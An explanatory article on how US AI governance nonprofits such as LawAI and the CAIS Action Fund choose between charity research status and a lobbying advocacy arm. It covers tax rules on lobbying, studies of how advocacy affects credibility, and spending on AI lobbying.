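# Nonpartisan research or an advocacy arm: how AI governance organizations choose

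## What may a research charity do, and what does an advocacy arm add?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Organizations in the United States that work on it have to decide whether to remain research charities, which may lobby only within limits, or to add a sister organization that may lobby freely. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has kept to legal research and advising governments. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, created the CAIS Action Fund in 2023 to do advocacy.

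The choice arises from the tax code. Section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts about thirty types of organization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, and the paragraph an organization falls under determines how much political work it may do. Paragraph (3) covers charities, including research institutes. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in return the charity must limit its lobbying and stay out of election campaigns entirely. Paragraph (4) covers social welfare organizations. A 501(c)(4) also pays no income tax on donations, but its donors get no deduction. It may spend all its money on lobbying that serves its social welfare purpose, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. An advocacy arm is a 501(c)(4) linked to a 501(c)(3)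 but incorporated separately.

### Tax status, lobbying, advocacy and partisanship

Tax status, lobbying, advocacy and partisanship are different things, but people in AI policy often confuse them, saying "a c4" when they mean a lobbying group and "nonpartisan" when they mean a group that does not lobby. Tax status is a legal fact about a corporation. Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislation, either by addressing lawmakers and their staff (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to do so (grassroots lobbying). Advocacy means arguing for a policy in order to influence decisions. Most advocacy is not lobbying, and it can take the form of a newspaper column, a lawsuit, a letter to a regulator or a street protest. Partisanship is a tie to a party or a candidate.

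An organization's tax status, its partisanship and whether it does advocacy are largely separate matters. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies and describes itself as a "nonpartisan advocacy organization" that wants bipartisan AI policy. It can be both because a group can press for a bill without caring which party passes it. PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, campaigns openly as a 501(c)(3). LawAI is a research group, but its *Annual Report 2025* lists drafting model legislation and briefing legislative staff among the year's services. The report also states that the institute has no affiliation with any party.

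"Nonpartisan" has another meaning in the tax rules on lobbying, where "nonpartisan analysis" is analysis that gives the reader a fair account of the facts. A one-sided paper on AI liability could fail that standard even if it favored no political party.

### The ban on election campaigns

A charity may not do even a limited amount of campaigning for or against a candidate. The statute forbids a 501(c)(3) to "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign for or against any candidate for public office, as quoted in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention*. The ban covers contributions to campaign funds and statements made on the charity's behalf, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. A charity that violates the ban can lose its tax exemption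 and owe excise taxes.

Charities may still educate voters if they do it evenhandedly. An AI policy charity could host a forum for all the candidates in a Senate race, or publish every candidate's answers to the same questions about AI. But if the charity graded the answers by how closely they matched its own views, it would be favoring some candidates over others, which is forbidden campaigning.

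This ban, often called the Johnson Amendment, has not changed for research charities, although news from 2025 and 2026 suggested it was weakening. National Religious Broadcasters, an association of Christian media organizations, and other religious groups sued over the ban in 2024. In July 2025 the IRS agreed to a settlement under which a church could speak in good faith to its congregation about politics during a service and keep its tax status. Matheson (2026) reported in *IRS Loses Bid to Approve Deal Allowing Church Political Speech* that a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026. The judge held that he had no jurisdiction because the settlement would restrain the collection of taxes, so he did not rule on the constitutional question. Three days later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026) announced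 plans for new guidance that would apply only to houses of worship.

The plaintiffs appealed, and in September 2026 the Justice Department took their side. The appeal concerns only whether the judge should have dismissed the case, as da Silva (2026) explained in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* on the lead plaintiff's website. The ban stays in force in the meantime. Even an outright victory for the plaintiffs would not help an AI institute, because it has no congregation and holds no services.

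### How much a charity may lobby

A charity may legally lobby, but by default "no substantial part" of its activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation. No statute or regulation sets a figure. The IRS decides case by case, on all the facts, and counts volunteers' hours as well as those of paid staff. Two old court decisions give rough markers. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), a federal appeals court found that lobbying was not substantial when it took less than 5% of an organization's time and effort. In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), the Court of Claims found that lobbying was substantial when it took roughly 16% to 20% of an organization's spending. Between those numbers, a charity can't be sure whether its lobbying is substantial. One year of excessive lobbying can end its tax exemption. The charity then owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers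 who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, charities complained about the vagueness, and in 1976 Congress offered them an alternative. Section 501(h) lets a charity choose the expenditure test, which replaces "substantial" with a dollar cap. To choose it, the charity files the one-page Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations cannot use the test.

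The cap depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what it spends on its mission. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025. If all of that counts, the cap under the schedule in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* is as follows.

| Slice of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
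| Remaining $3,600,000 | 5% | $180,000 |
| Total, $5,100,000 | | $405,000 |

A charity can spend at most a quarter of its total lobbying limit on grassroots lobbying, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. For LawAI, that comes to $101,250. The true limits would be slightly lower, because exempt purpose expenditures exclude investment management, unrelated business and certain fundraising costs, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. At LawAI's size, each $100,000 of excluded costs lowers the total limit by only $5,000.

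LawAI has 28 people, and staff costs were about 71% of its expenses, so $405,000 would pay for roughly three employees to work only on lobbying. It is also more than the $310,000 that the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, although that figure follows federal disclosure rules, which define lobbying somewhat differently from the tax rules. A charity of LawAI's size could therefore lobby about as much as an existing advocacy arm without creating its own.

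The larger a charity's budget, the smaller the share it may spend on lobbying. A charity with a budget of $500,000 may spend 20%, LawAI about 8%, and a charity with a budget of $50 million 2%. The cap stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

A charity that exceeds the cap owes a 25% tax on the excess, so LawAI would owe $25,000 if it spent $505,000 on direct lobbying in a year like 2025. It would risk losing its exemption only if its lobbying over a four-year period exceeded 150% of the combined caps for those years. At a constant budget, that means an average above $607,500 a year.

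The expenditure test also helps campaigning charities because it counts only money. Lobbying by unpaid volunteers uses up none of the cap, as the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990) confirms. For a group whose supporters write to Congress in their own time, this could matter more than the size of the cap, though the charity's own spending on organizing them still counts.

### What does not count as lobbying

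Many conversations with Congress do not count toward the dollar cap. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, which governs charities that have chosen the expenditure test, a message to a legislator or a legislator's staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes proposals not yet introduced, so a model bill can qualify. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's telephone number or a petition to sign.

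These definitions leave a charity a lot of room. It can give a state legislator a paper on the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks without lobbying, provided the paper endorses no bill. It can also publish an article praising a pending AI bill and recommending that the legislature enact it, which is generally not lobbying if the article doesn't encourage readers to act on the bill. But sending the same article to a committee's members on its own initiative is direct lobbying unless an exception applies.

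The lobbying exception that matters most to a research institute covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Bolder Advocacy's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* (2018) explains that a charity need not count a qualifying paper as a lobbying expense, even if the paper otherwise meets the definition of lobbying. The paper may take a side, and may even conclude that Congress should reject a particular bill. But it must present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and it may not directly encourage them to contact legislators. The charity must also distribute it broadly, not just to people who already agree.

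When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, LawAI briefed congressional staff and published a commentary concluding that the proposal raised significant problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what senators may put in a budget bill. Such a commentary can count as lobbying if it reflects a view on the bill without giving a full and fair argument. A careful legal memo will usually meet that standard, but a two-page summary that gives only the memo's conclusion might not.

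A paper that didn't count as lobbying when a charity published it can count later because of how the charity uses it. Suppose a charity publishes a report that takes a view on a bill and then, two months later, mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The cost of the report may now count as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of the letter. Under the regulation, only report costs that the charity paid in the six months before the mailing can count, and none count if the charity had already distributed the report substantially for other purposes.

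One factor in deciding why a charity wrote a report is whether the charity itself, a related organization or an unrelated one later used it for lobbying. If an unrelated group used it, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence of collusion before it can count the report's cost as lobbying by the charity. The charity doesn't have that protection if its advocacy arm used the report. The safest course is for the charity to publish its research widely before the arm builds a public campaign on it. This rule applies only to grassroots campaigns, so the report does not retroactively become lobbying by the charity if the arm only gives it to a senator's office.

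The exception for technical advice has stricter formal requirements. If a legislative body, committee or subcommittee asks in writing, a charity may advise it on a bill, and may give opinions if asked for them. The charity must make its answer available to every member of the body that asked. A request from a single legislator does not qualify, and neither does an email from a staffer, which is how most such requests arrive. In one of the regulation's examples, a senator's aide writes to an organization for more information and the organization replies with a view on a bill. That reply counts as direct lobbying unless another exception covers it. A charity that testifies against a bill is likewise lobbying unless it first obtains a letter from the committee, which makes the testimony technical advice.

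Comments to agencies fall outside the definition of lobbying, because an agency that writes rules is not legislating. A charity can send a regulator a complete draft rule and argue for it forcefully, and none of the spending counts toward its lobbying cap. It can even ask a member of Congress to write to the agency in support. This applies only when the charity is trying to influence a rule or another executive decision. If it approaches an agency official who helps to shape legislation, and its main purpose is to influence a bill, the approach is direct lobbying. A good deal of American AI policy is made through export controls, procurement rules and agency standards, so charities can try to influence much of it without lobbying.

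The regulation also exempts discussion of broad social and economic problems, and "self-defense", meaning communications about legislation that could affect the charity's own existence, powers or tax status.

### How a charity and its advocacy arm fit together

With that much room, a charity gains less from an advocacy arm than people tend to assume, but the arm can lobby beyond the cap, run grassroots campaigns of any size and take part in elections within the legal limits for a 501(c)(4). The Supreme Court accepted the arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying and observed that a charity could lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. The Court understood the IRS to require separate incorporation and records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying, and most of the practical arrangements between the two groups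 follow from those requirements.

To add an advocacy arm, the founders first create a second corporation under state law, with its own charter and bylaws, and notify the IRS within 60 days that it intends to operate as a 501(c)(4). The arm needs its own board, which meets separately and keeps its own minutes. The same people may sit on both boards, and the charity may appoint the arm's directors, but lawyers usually advise having some directors who serve on only one. If the two boards are identical and never meet separately, a court or the IRS has more reason to treat the two corporations as one organization, and the arm's lobbying and election work would then count as the charity's own.

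Money comes next. Each corporation has its own bank account, books and annual tax return, and each raises its own funds, since a donor to the arm must know that the gift is not deductible. The two may share an office, equipment and employees under a written agreement, provided that the arm pays its full share. For staff this means timesheets. Take a policy director who earns $150,000 from the charity and spends 40% of her time on the arm's work: the arm reimburses the charity $60,000, plus 40% of her benefits and a matching share of rent and other overhead. If the arm pays less than that, the charity is subsidizing it, and the subsidy can count as the charity's own lobbying. Where election work is involved, no subsidy is lawful. (Whether she must also register as a lobbyist is a separate matter with its own thresholds.)

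The charity may make grants to its advocacy arm, but only for purposes the charity could pursue itself, and never for political campaigns. A grant does not count as lobbying if the charity restricts it to a specific charitable project that includes no lobbying, such as a public report, and tracks it with proper records. General support is riskier because, for a charity under the expenditure test, Treasury regulations treat an unrestricted grant as lobbying to the extent that the recipient lobbies, counting it toward the recipient's grassroots lobbying first.

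Suppose a charity with LawAI's budget gives $200,000 in general support to an arm that spends $150,000 on grassroots lobbying and $300,000 on direct lobbying. The first $150,000 of the grant counts as the charity's grassroots lobbying and the other $50,000 as direct lobbying. The total is well under the charity's overall lobbying limit of $405,000, but the grassroots part exceeds its own limit of $101,250 by $48,750, and the charity owes a tax of about $12,200. A charity therefore cannot use deductible gifts to fund most of its arm's lobbying, and the arm has to raise that money elsewhere. The arm can make grants to the charity with little difficulty, since a 501(c)(4) may support charitable work freely.

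Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive a federal award, grant or loan, even if private donations pay for all of its lobbying. A charity remains eligible, although it may not spend federal grant money on lobbying. A research group that hopes for federal grants therefore has a strong reason to keep its research in the charity and lobby through a second corporation, instead of converting the whole organization to a 501(c)(4).

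## Why do some groups stay with nonpartisan research?

LawAI works closely with lawmakers but has no advocacy arm. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea for the institute to a Harvard Law School group in 2018 devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. The founders launched it in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, they looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before deciding that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time.

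In its principles, on the same page, LawAI describes itself as "non-partisan" and independent, but it doesn't aim for academic detachment. Staff talk often with decision-makers, try to make their recommendations usable, and turn "vague wish lists into concrete text". They are willing to pass up small wins and quick publicity. The principles don't rule out lobbying, and LawAI tells donors that their gifts support "engaging with policymakers".

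In 2025, besides publishing papers, LawAI briefed congressional staff on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, drafted model legislation and regulation, and reviewed proposed policies for state and federal legislatures. It also sent comments to a working group preparing a report for California on advanced AI models. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of a voluntary code for AI companies. The office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Winter also told a European Parliament committee that the law should require AI systems to refuse illegal actions. LawAI says it helps advocacy organizations, among others, craft policy, so groups that do lobby can draw on its analysis.

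### Which of these tasks could be lobbying?

Several of these tasks could count as lobbying under the tax rules, depending on who asked for the work and whether it took a side on a particular bill.

| Task | Lobbying if, for example | Probably not lobbying if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model legislation | LawAI sends a legislator a draft and recommends it | A committee asked for the draft in writing and all its members can see it |
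| Reviewing a bill | The review goes to a legislator's aide and favors or opposes the bill | The review explains what the bill would do and takes no position |
| Briefing staff on the moratorium | LawAI urges them to reject it | LawAI answers questions about Senate procedure |
| Advising the European AI Office | The main purpose is to influence new legislation | The advice concerns how to apply existing law |
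| Testifying to the European Parliament | The testimony supports a specific legislative proposal | The testimony discusses a broad problem and no specific proposal |
| Helping advocacy organizations | LawAI helps to write their appeal to legislators | LawAI explains the law to them |

The annual report describes the tasks too briefly to settle these questions. An answer in the middle column would not mean that LawAI broke any rule, since charities are allowed to do some lobbying.

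### Trust, access and money

The main argument for staying with research is that it earns trust, and trust brings access. A congressional aide with three days to understand a bill needs someone to explain it, but if the adviser also wants a particular vote, the aide has to work out how much that has biased the advice. An adviser who asks for nothing is safer to consult, and aides in both parties can do so without appearing to join a campaign. Researchers who talk to aides learn which questions matter and can send memos while the bill can still be changed. An analysis of the Byrd Rule, for example, is very useful in the weeks before a Senate vote but of little use afterwards.

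This argument fits LawAI's account of June 2025, when it says it became the "go-to advisor" on questions ranging from federal broadband funding to the litigation risks facing states. But this is LawAI's own assessment, and its expertise and speed could explain the demand just as well as its lack of an advocacy arm. If aides mainly want accurate answers on short notice, LawAI could add an advocacy arm and lose little, but it could lose a lot if they value that it asks nothing of them.

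Charity status also gives a group access to more funders. These include donors who want the tax deduction and people who give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants. LawAI depends on such gifts. Its revenue rose from $963,000 in 2023 to $7.9 million in 2024, and contributions made up 98% of the 2024 total, according to ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a summary of tax filings under the institute's legal name. Program services, the category that includes consulting fees, brought in only $151,000.

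That is a good reason not to convert the whole institute into a 501(c)(4), but a weaker reason not to add an arm, because the charity could still receive deductible gifts. It would lose money only if some donors disliked its association with the arm or gave to the arm instead.

### Do people trust advocates less?

The trust argument depends on the testable claim that people believe a source less when it advocates. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes the experiment closest to a think tank's situation. He asked policy analysts in the British Columbia government to rate the credibility of excerpts from research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a way of taxing couples. For half of the analysts, he randomly switched the names of the organizations that had produced the excerpts but left the text unchanged.

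When analysts believed that a paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, came from University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%. When they believed that a paper by Toronto economists came from a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68%. Overall, analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups that do research. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports that repeating the experiment in three more provincial governments produced the same pattern.

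These results support the case for nonpartisan research, since the raters were officials who use policy research at work. They also suggest that a reputation for ideology accounts for much of the drop in ratings, and a think tank can acquire one without lobbying. But the raters were Canadian civil servants, whereas a congressional aide works for an elected politician and may be happy to use a source that shares the politician's views.

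Experiments on scientists help to separate advocacy from partisanship. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. Some versions of the post only described recent evidence, while others called for action in general or for a specific policy. The sample was 1,235 people, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Wilson's credibility held up even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear plants, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

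These results, published in 2017, are the best evidence against the claim that any advocacy reduces trust. But a single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and none of the versions was openly partisan. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say anything at all, according to the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

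A newer paper, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), found that activism reduced scientists' credibility, though only slightly when the activism was ordinary. In the first study, 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers rated the activist as less competent by about 0.15 standard deviations, but they agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally. In the second study, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested while trying to block a train, and the comparison scientist only taught and did research. Trust in the activist's expertise was lower by 0.63 standard deviations, and trust in the whole research field fell as well. Writing to politicians, the activity closest to lobbying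 in either study, was included only in the first, where the effect was small.

Academics can lose credibility by expressing partisan views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts, and confirmed the main results with another 2,000. On average, respondents found strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. The penalties were 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats.

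The averages combine audiences that responded differently, however. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning academics about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. Neutrality therefore matters most to a group that needs the trust of both parties, and a group that works with only one might even gain from taking its side.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effects of a real endorsement. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans and told half of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the news lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. The share of them who asked for a *Nature* article on vaccines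 and new COVID variants also fell, from 37% to about 23%. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement changed almost nobody's view of either candidate.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had made one. A group with a long record of neutrality may therefore have more to lose from taking sides than one that people already see as political.

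Together, the experiments give a research group good reason to avoid parties and candidates, but much less reason to avoid all lobbying. Charities are already barred from endorsing candidates, so Zhang's result applies mainly to an advocacy arm that uses its freedom to do election work. An arm that lobbies both parties for a bill is more like Dr. Wilson arguing about coal plants.

All of this evidence applies only loosely to think tanks. Apart from Doberstein's analysts and 135 journalists whom Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed, the raters were members of the public who read about a stranger or a journal once. Congressional staff deal with the same organizations for years and can check whether past advice was right. That could protect a group that lobbies honestly, but staff will also remember a grievance.

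### What happened to the Heritage Foundation

None of these experiments involved a charity with a sister organization, so they don't show whether people blame a charity for what its advocacy arm does. One real case involves the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Its advocacy arm, Heritage Action, campaigned in 2013 to split a large farm bill in two, according to Talking Points Memo's *Heritage Foundation Barred From GOP House Group's Meetings*. It then opposed the bill that contained only the farm programs. The Republican Study Committee, a group of 172 conservative House members, responded by barring the foundation's employees from its weekly meetings, which they had attended for decades, according to The Hagstrom Report's summary of a *National Journal* article (2013).

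The foundation and Heritage Action were separate organizations, but the legislators punished the foundation for Heritage Action's conduct. Republican lawmakers were still angry in January 2015, when they confronted the foundation's president, mostly over the scorecard Heritage Action used to grade their votes (Political Wire, *GOP Lawmakers Confront Heritage Over Ratings*, 2015). Members of Congress told The Daily Beast that committees had become reluctant to rely on Heritage's research (*The Group Too Radical for Republicans*). Scholars from the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, received nearly twice as many invitations to testify as Heritage's that year.

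This is the best evidence that an arm can make its sister charity lose access, in this case to the people who agreed with it most. But Heritage Action publicly graded its own allies and fought them over bills, which an arm can choose not to do. The exclusion also wasn't permanent. In June 2026 the same committee met with Heritage representatives about the federal deficit, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Group Convenes Budget Experts on Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026).

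### Polarization and bad law

Another fear is that if AI safety groups campaign for bills and one party takes up their cause, the other party may come to oppose AI safety itself. Thürmer and colleagues review a survey, conducted before and after the 2017 March for Science, that gives this fear some support. Liberals' attitudes toward scientists improved after the march, while conservatives' attitudes worsened.

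People can lose trust in a messenger without changing their minds about the message, though. Zhang also showed participants a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, attributed to *Nature*. Hearing about the endorsement had no significant effect on whether Trump supporters believed that humans cause climate change. But one message in one survey is a weak test of what years of campaigning would do. Climate change was also already a partisan issue, and opinion on a newer subject might move more easily. It is reasonable to worry that campaigning would polarize opinion, but these studies don't establish that it would.

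An advocacy group also risks getting a law passed too early. It has to back and defend a particular text, and a badly designed AI law may be hard to repeal once companies and agencies have built their procedures around it. LawAI's annual report describes a choice between stifling innovation by regulating too early and losing control by waiting too long. Its answer is "radical optionality", which means favoring measures that help governments learn and change course, such as plans for bringing technical experts into government during an AI emergency.

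A research group can revise its advice more easily than a lobbying group can abandon a bill it has promised its supporters. But a preference for keeping options open can itself be a position on legislation, because it sometimes requires getting a law passed or opposing one. The proposed moratorium, for example, would have closed off options for the states, so a group that wanted to preserve flexibility had a reason to oppose it.

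### Research groups also face suspicion

A group that doesn't lobby can still be accused of serving its funders. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with major funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the fellows shifted attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and toward rules that could favor leading AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the program existed to push an agenda. A promise not to lobby would not have answered the critics, because they objected to the funding and to where the fellows worked.

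A critic could raise similar questions about LawAI, given its roots in effective altruism. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* lists $5.5 million in grants to the institute from 2021 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that has financed most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave only $75,000 of that, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, gave $15,000. About $5 million came through National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. The listing doesn't identify the account holders, so an outsider can't tell whether one donor or many recommended the money. LawAI says its donors are diverse. Naming the largest ones would do more to answer the critic's questions than staying out of lobbying does.

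Charity status does not protect groups from political pressure either. On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were developing a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of left-leaning nonprofits and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The organizations under review included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. In a September 2 letter to the Treasury and the IRS (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock pointed out that federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer, and they asked for the blueprint by September 15.

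Two months after that deadline, the New York Times reported that the administration's campaign against left-wing organizations had led the IRS to open at least four criminal cases. According to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), the parts of the memo that the newspaper saw did not name the subjects, so it is unclear whether any organization in the senators' letter is among them. Walker (2026), in *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups*, linked the investigations to a directive that President Trump issued after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

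Avoiding lobbying and election work removes some legal grounds for an audit. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026) lists electioneering and excessive lobbying as possible triggers, but it also lists activities that don't fit a charity's exempt purpose, a ground more open to interpretation. *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) explains that revocation is slow and that a charity can contest it through an independent appeal and then in federal court. Even so, an investigation takes staff time, adds legal fees and may frighten donors. A charity also has more to lose from revocation than a 501(c)(4), whose donors never had a tax deduction.

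The organizations the senators named do not work mainly on AI, but a legal institute can displease an administration without lobbying or supporting a party. In a November 2025 commentary on a leaked executive order against state AI laws, LawAI questioned the legal grounds for the order's litigation task force and raised concerns about its plan to withhold federal grants.

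## Why do other groups add an advocacy arm?

CAIS started the Action Fund in July 2023, two months after it published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies signed the warning. The fund raised $718,870 in its first half-year and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024 it raised $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million with four employees, according to the tax return reproduced by Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings.

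Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS and is also the Action Fund's unpaid president, a role that took about five hours a week in 2024. Varun Krovi runs the fund from day to day. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, he is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.

### The campaign for SB 1047

The fund's biggest known campaign was for California's SB 1047, which it co-sponsored in 2024. In Sacramento, a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs a bill and helps its author draft and promote it. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to write and follow a safety plan, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. He objected that it singled out models by size and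 cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The first campaign may have helped SB 53 become law, but nobody can say how much the Action Fund's spending contributed to that.

The fund's total lobbying spending that year is also unclear. The fund reportedly disclosed $270,000 of federal lobbying for 2024 and $310,000 for 2025, but its 2024 tax return lists $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists alone. The federal figure leaves out state lobbying, and work on California's SB 1047 probably explains much of the gap. Adding the two 2024 figures would count some money twice, because a group's federal total includes what it pays outside firms for federal work.

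CAIS spent about $7.16 million in 2024, which would allow it about $508,000 of lobbying as a charity under the expenditure test. The federal lobbying fits easily within that limit, but the outside fees on the tax return would have used nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for the time of the fund's own staff. On these figures, CAIS could have done either year's federal lobbying without an arm, but it needed the higher limit in the year of a big state bill.

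An arm also allows more grassroots lobbying. As a charity, CAIS could have spent only about $127,000 of its limit on grassroots lobbying, which is not much for a campaign in a state of 39 million people. An arm's staff also don't have to consider whether each memo to a legislator counts toward a cap. And an arm is allowed to do some election work, although the Action Fund reported none in 2024.

An advocacy arm can also address a different audience from the charity's. On its 2024 tax return, the CAIS Action Fund said its purpose was to reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". It now describes its work as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against threats to national security. Its priorities are chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, malicious use of AI, and American leadership in global cooperation on safety. This wording suits a Congress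 that worries about China, but a charity that publishes research on catastrophic risk might not want to describe its own work that way.

### Research does not turn itself into law

Supporters of advocacy argue that good policy ideas don't spread or pass by themselves. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), makes this case at length. If a researcher shows that employees of AI companies need legal protection when they report dangers, somebody still has to turn that result into a bill, find a legislator to introduce it, win over a committee and answer the companies' objections. The advocate guessed that an aide who covers several subjects has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An aide that busy is unlikely to read a long paper unless someone brings it to the office and explains why it matters.

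This criticism only partly applies to LawAI because it drafts bills and briefs aides itself. But passing a bill also requires winning votes, and a charity has limited money for that.

The same author estimated that the United States has the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He sorted people by job title using organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He argued that this ratio is backwards because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does less good when there are few advocates to use it.

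The count is rough because the author relied on what he called snap judgments about who works on AI governance. He did not publish the list, so outsiders can't easily check it. He also left out CAIP's ten employees because he thought they would probably soon have to find other jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Job titles are also a poor guide, since a LawAI "researcher" may spend part of the week briefing congressional staff. The comparison with builders is also imperfect, because a surveyor can work on only one site at a time, while any number of people can use a good legal memo, including legislators and lobbyists who aren't in the count.

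A former CAIP employee separately estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. He searched the grants that funders list publicly and found that under 2% went to direct advocacy. He then raised the figure because funders may not report political grants and the lists leave out individual donors. His 90% confidence range was 1% to 15%. His best guess for all AI safety spending was $800 million a year, which would put direct advocacy between $8 million and $120 million.

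Both men had worked for an advocacy group that failed to raise enough money, so they had reason to see the field as short of advocates. They may still be right, but nobody without that history seems to have published a comparable count. The funding estimate is also out of date. Two former members of Congress launched the advocacy group Public First Action in late 2025, and it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That is four times the $20 million a year that the former employee thought most likely for the whole field.

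### How much does the industry lobby?

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI that year, most of them for corporate interests. They made up about 26% of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who reported AI as an issue even once, so it reflects how widely clients cared about AI rather than how many lobbyists worked on it full time.

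Advocates for more safety funding sometimes compare totals like these with the Action Fund's $310,000 of lobbying in 2025, and they describe the Action Fund as the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). The amount is correct, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported about $2.1 million for the same year, so the description is wrong, at least if ARI counts as an AI safety group. ARI is a bipartisan advocacy organization that wants guardrails on AI, and the same advocates mention it as a rare example of a 501(c)(4) that a large AI safety funder supported. It disclosed $230,000 of lobbying for the third quarter of 2024, nearly as much as the Action Fund disclosed for that whole year (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024).

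| Who lobbied | Reported federal lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|
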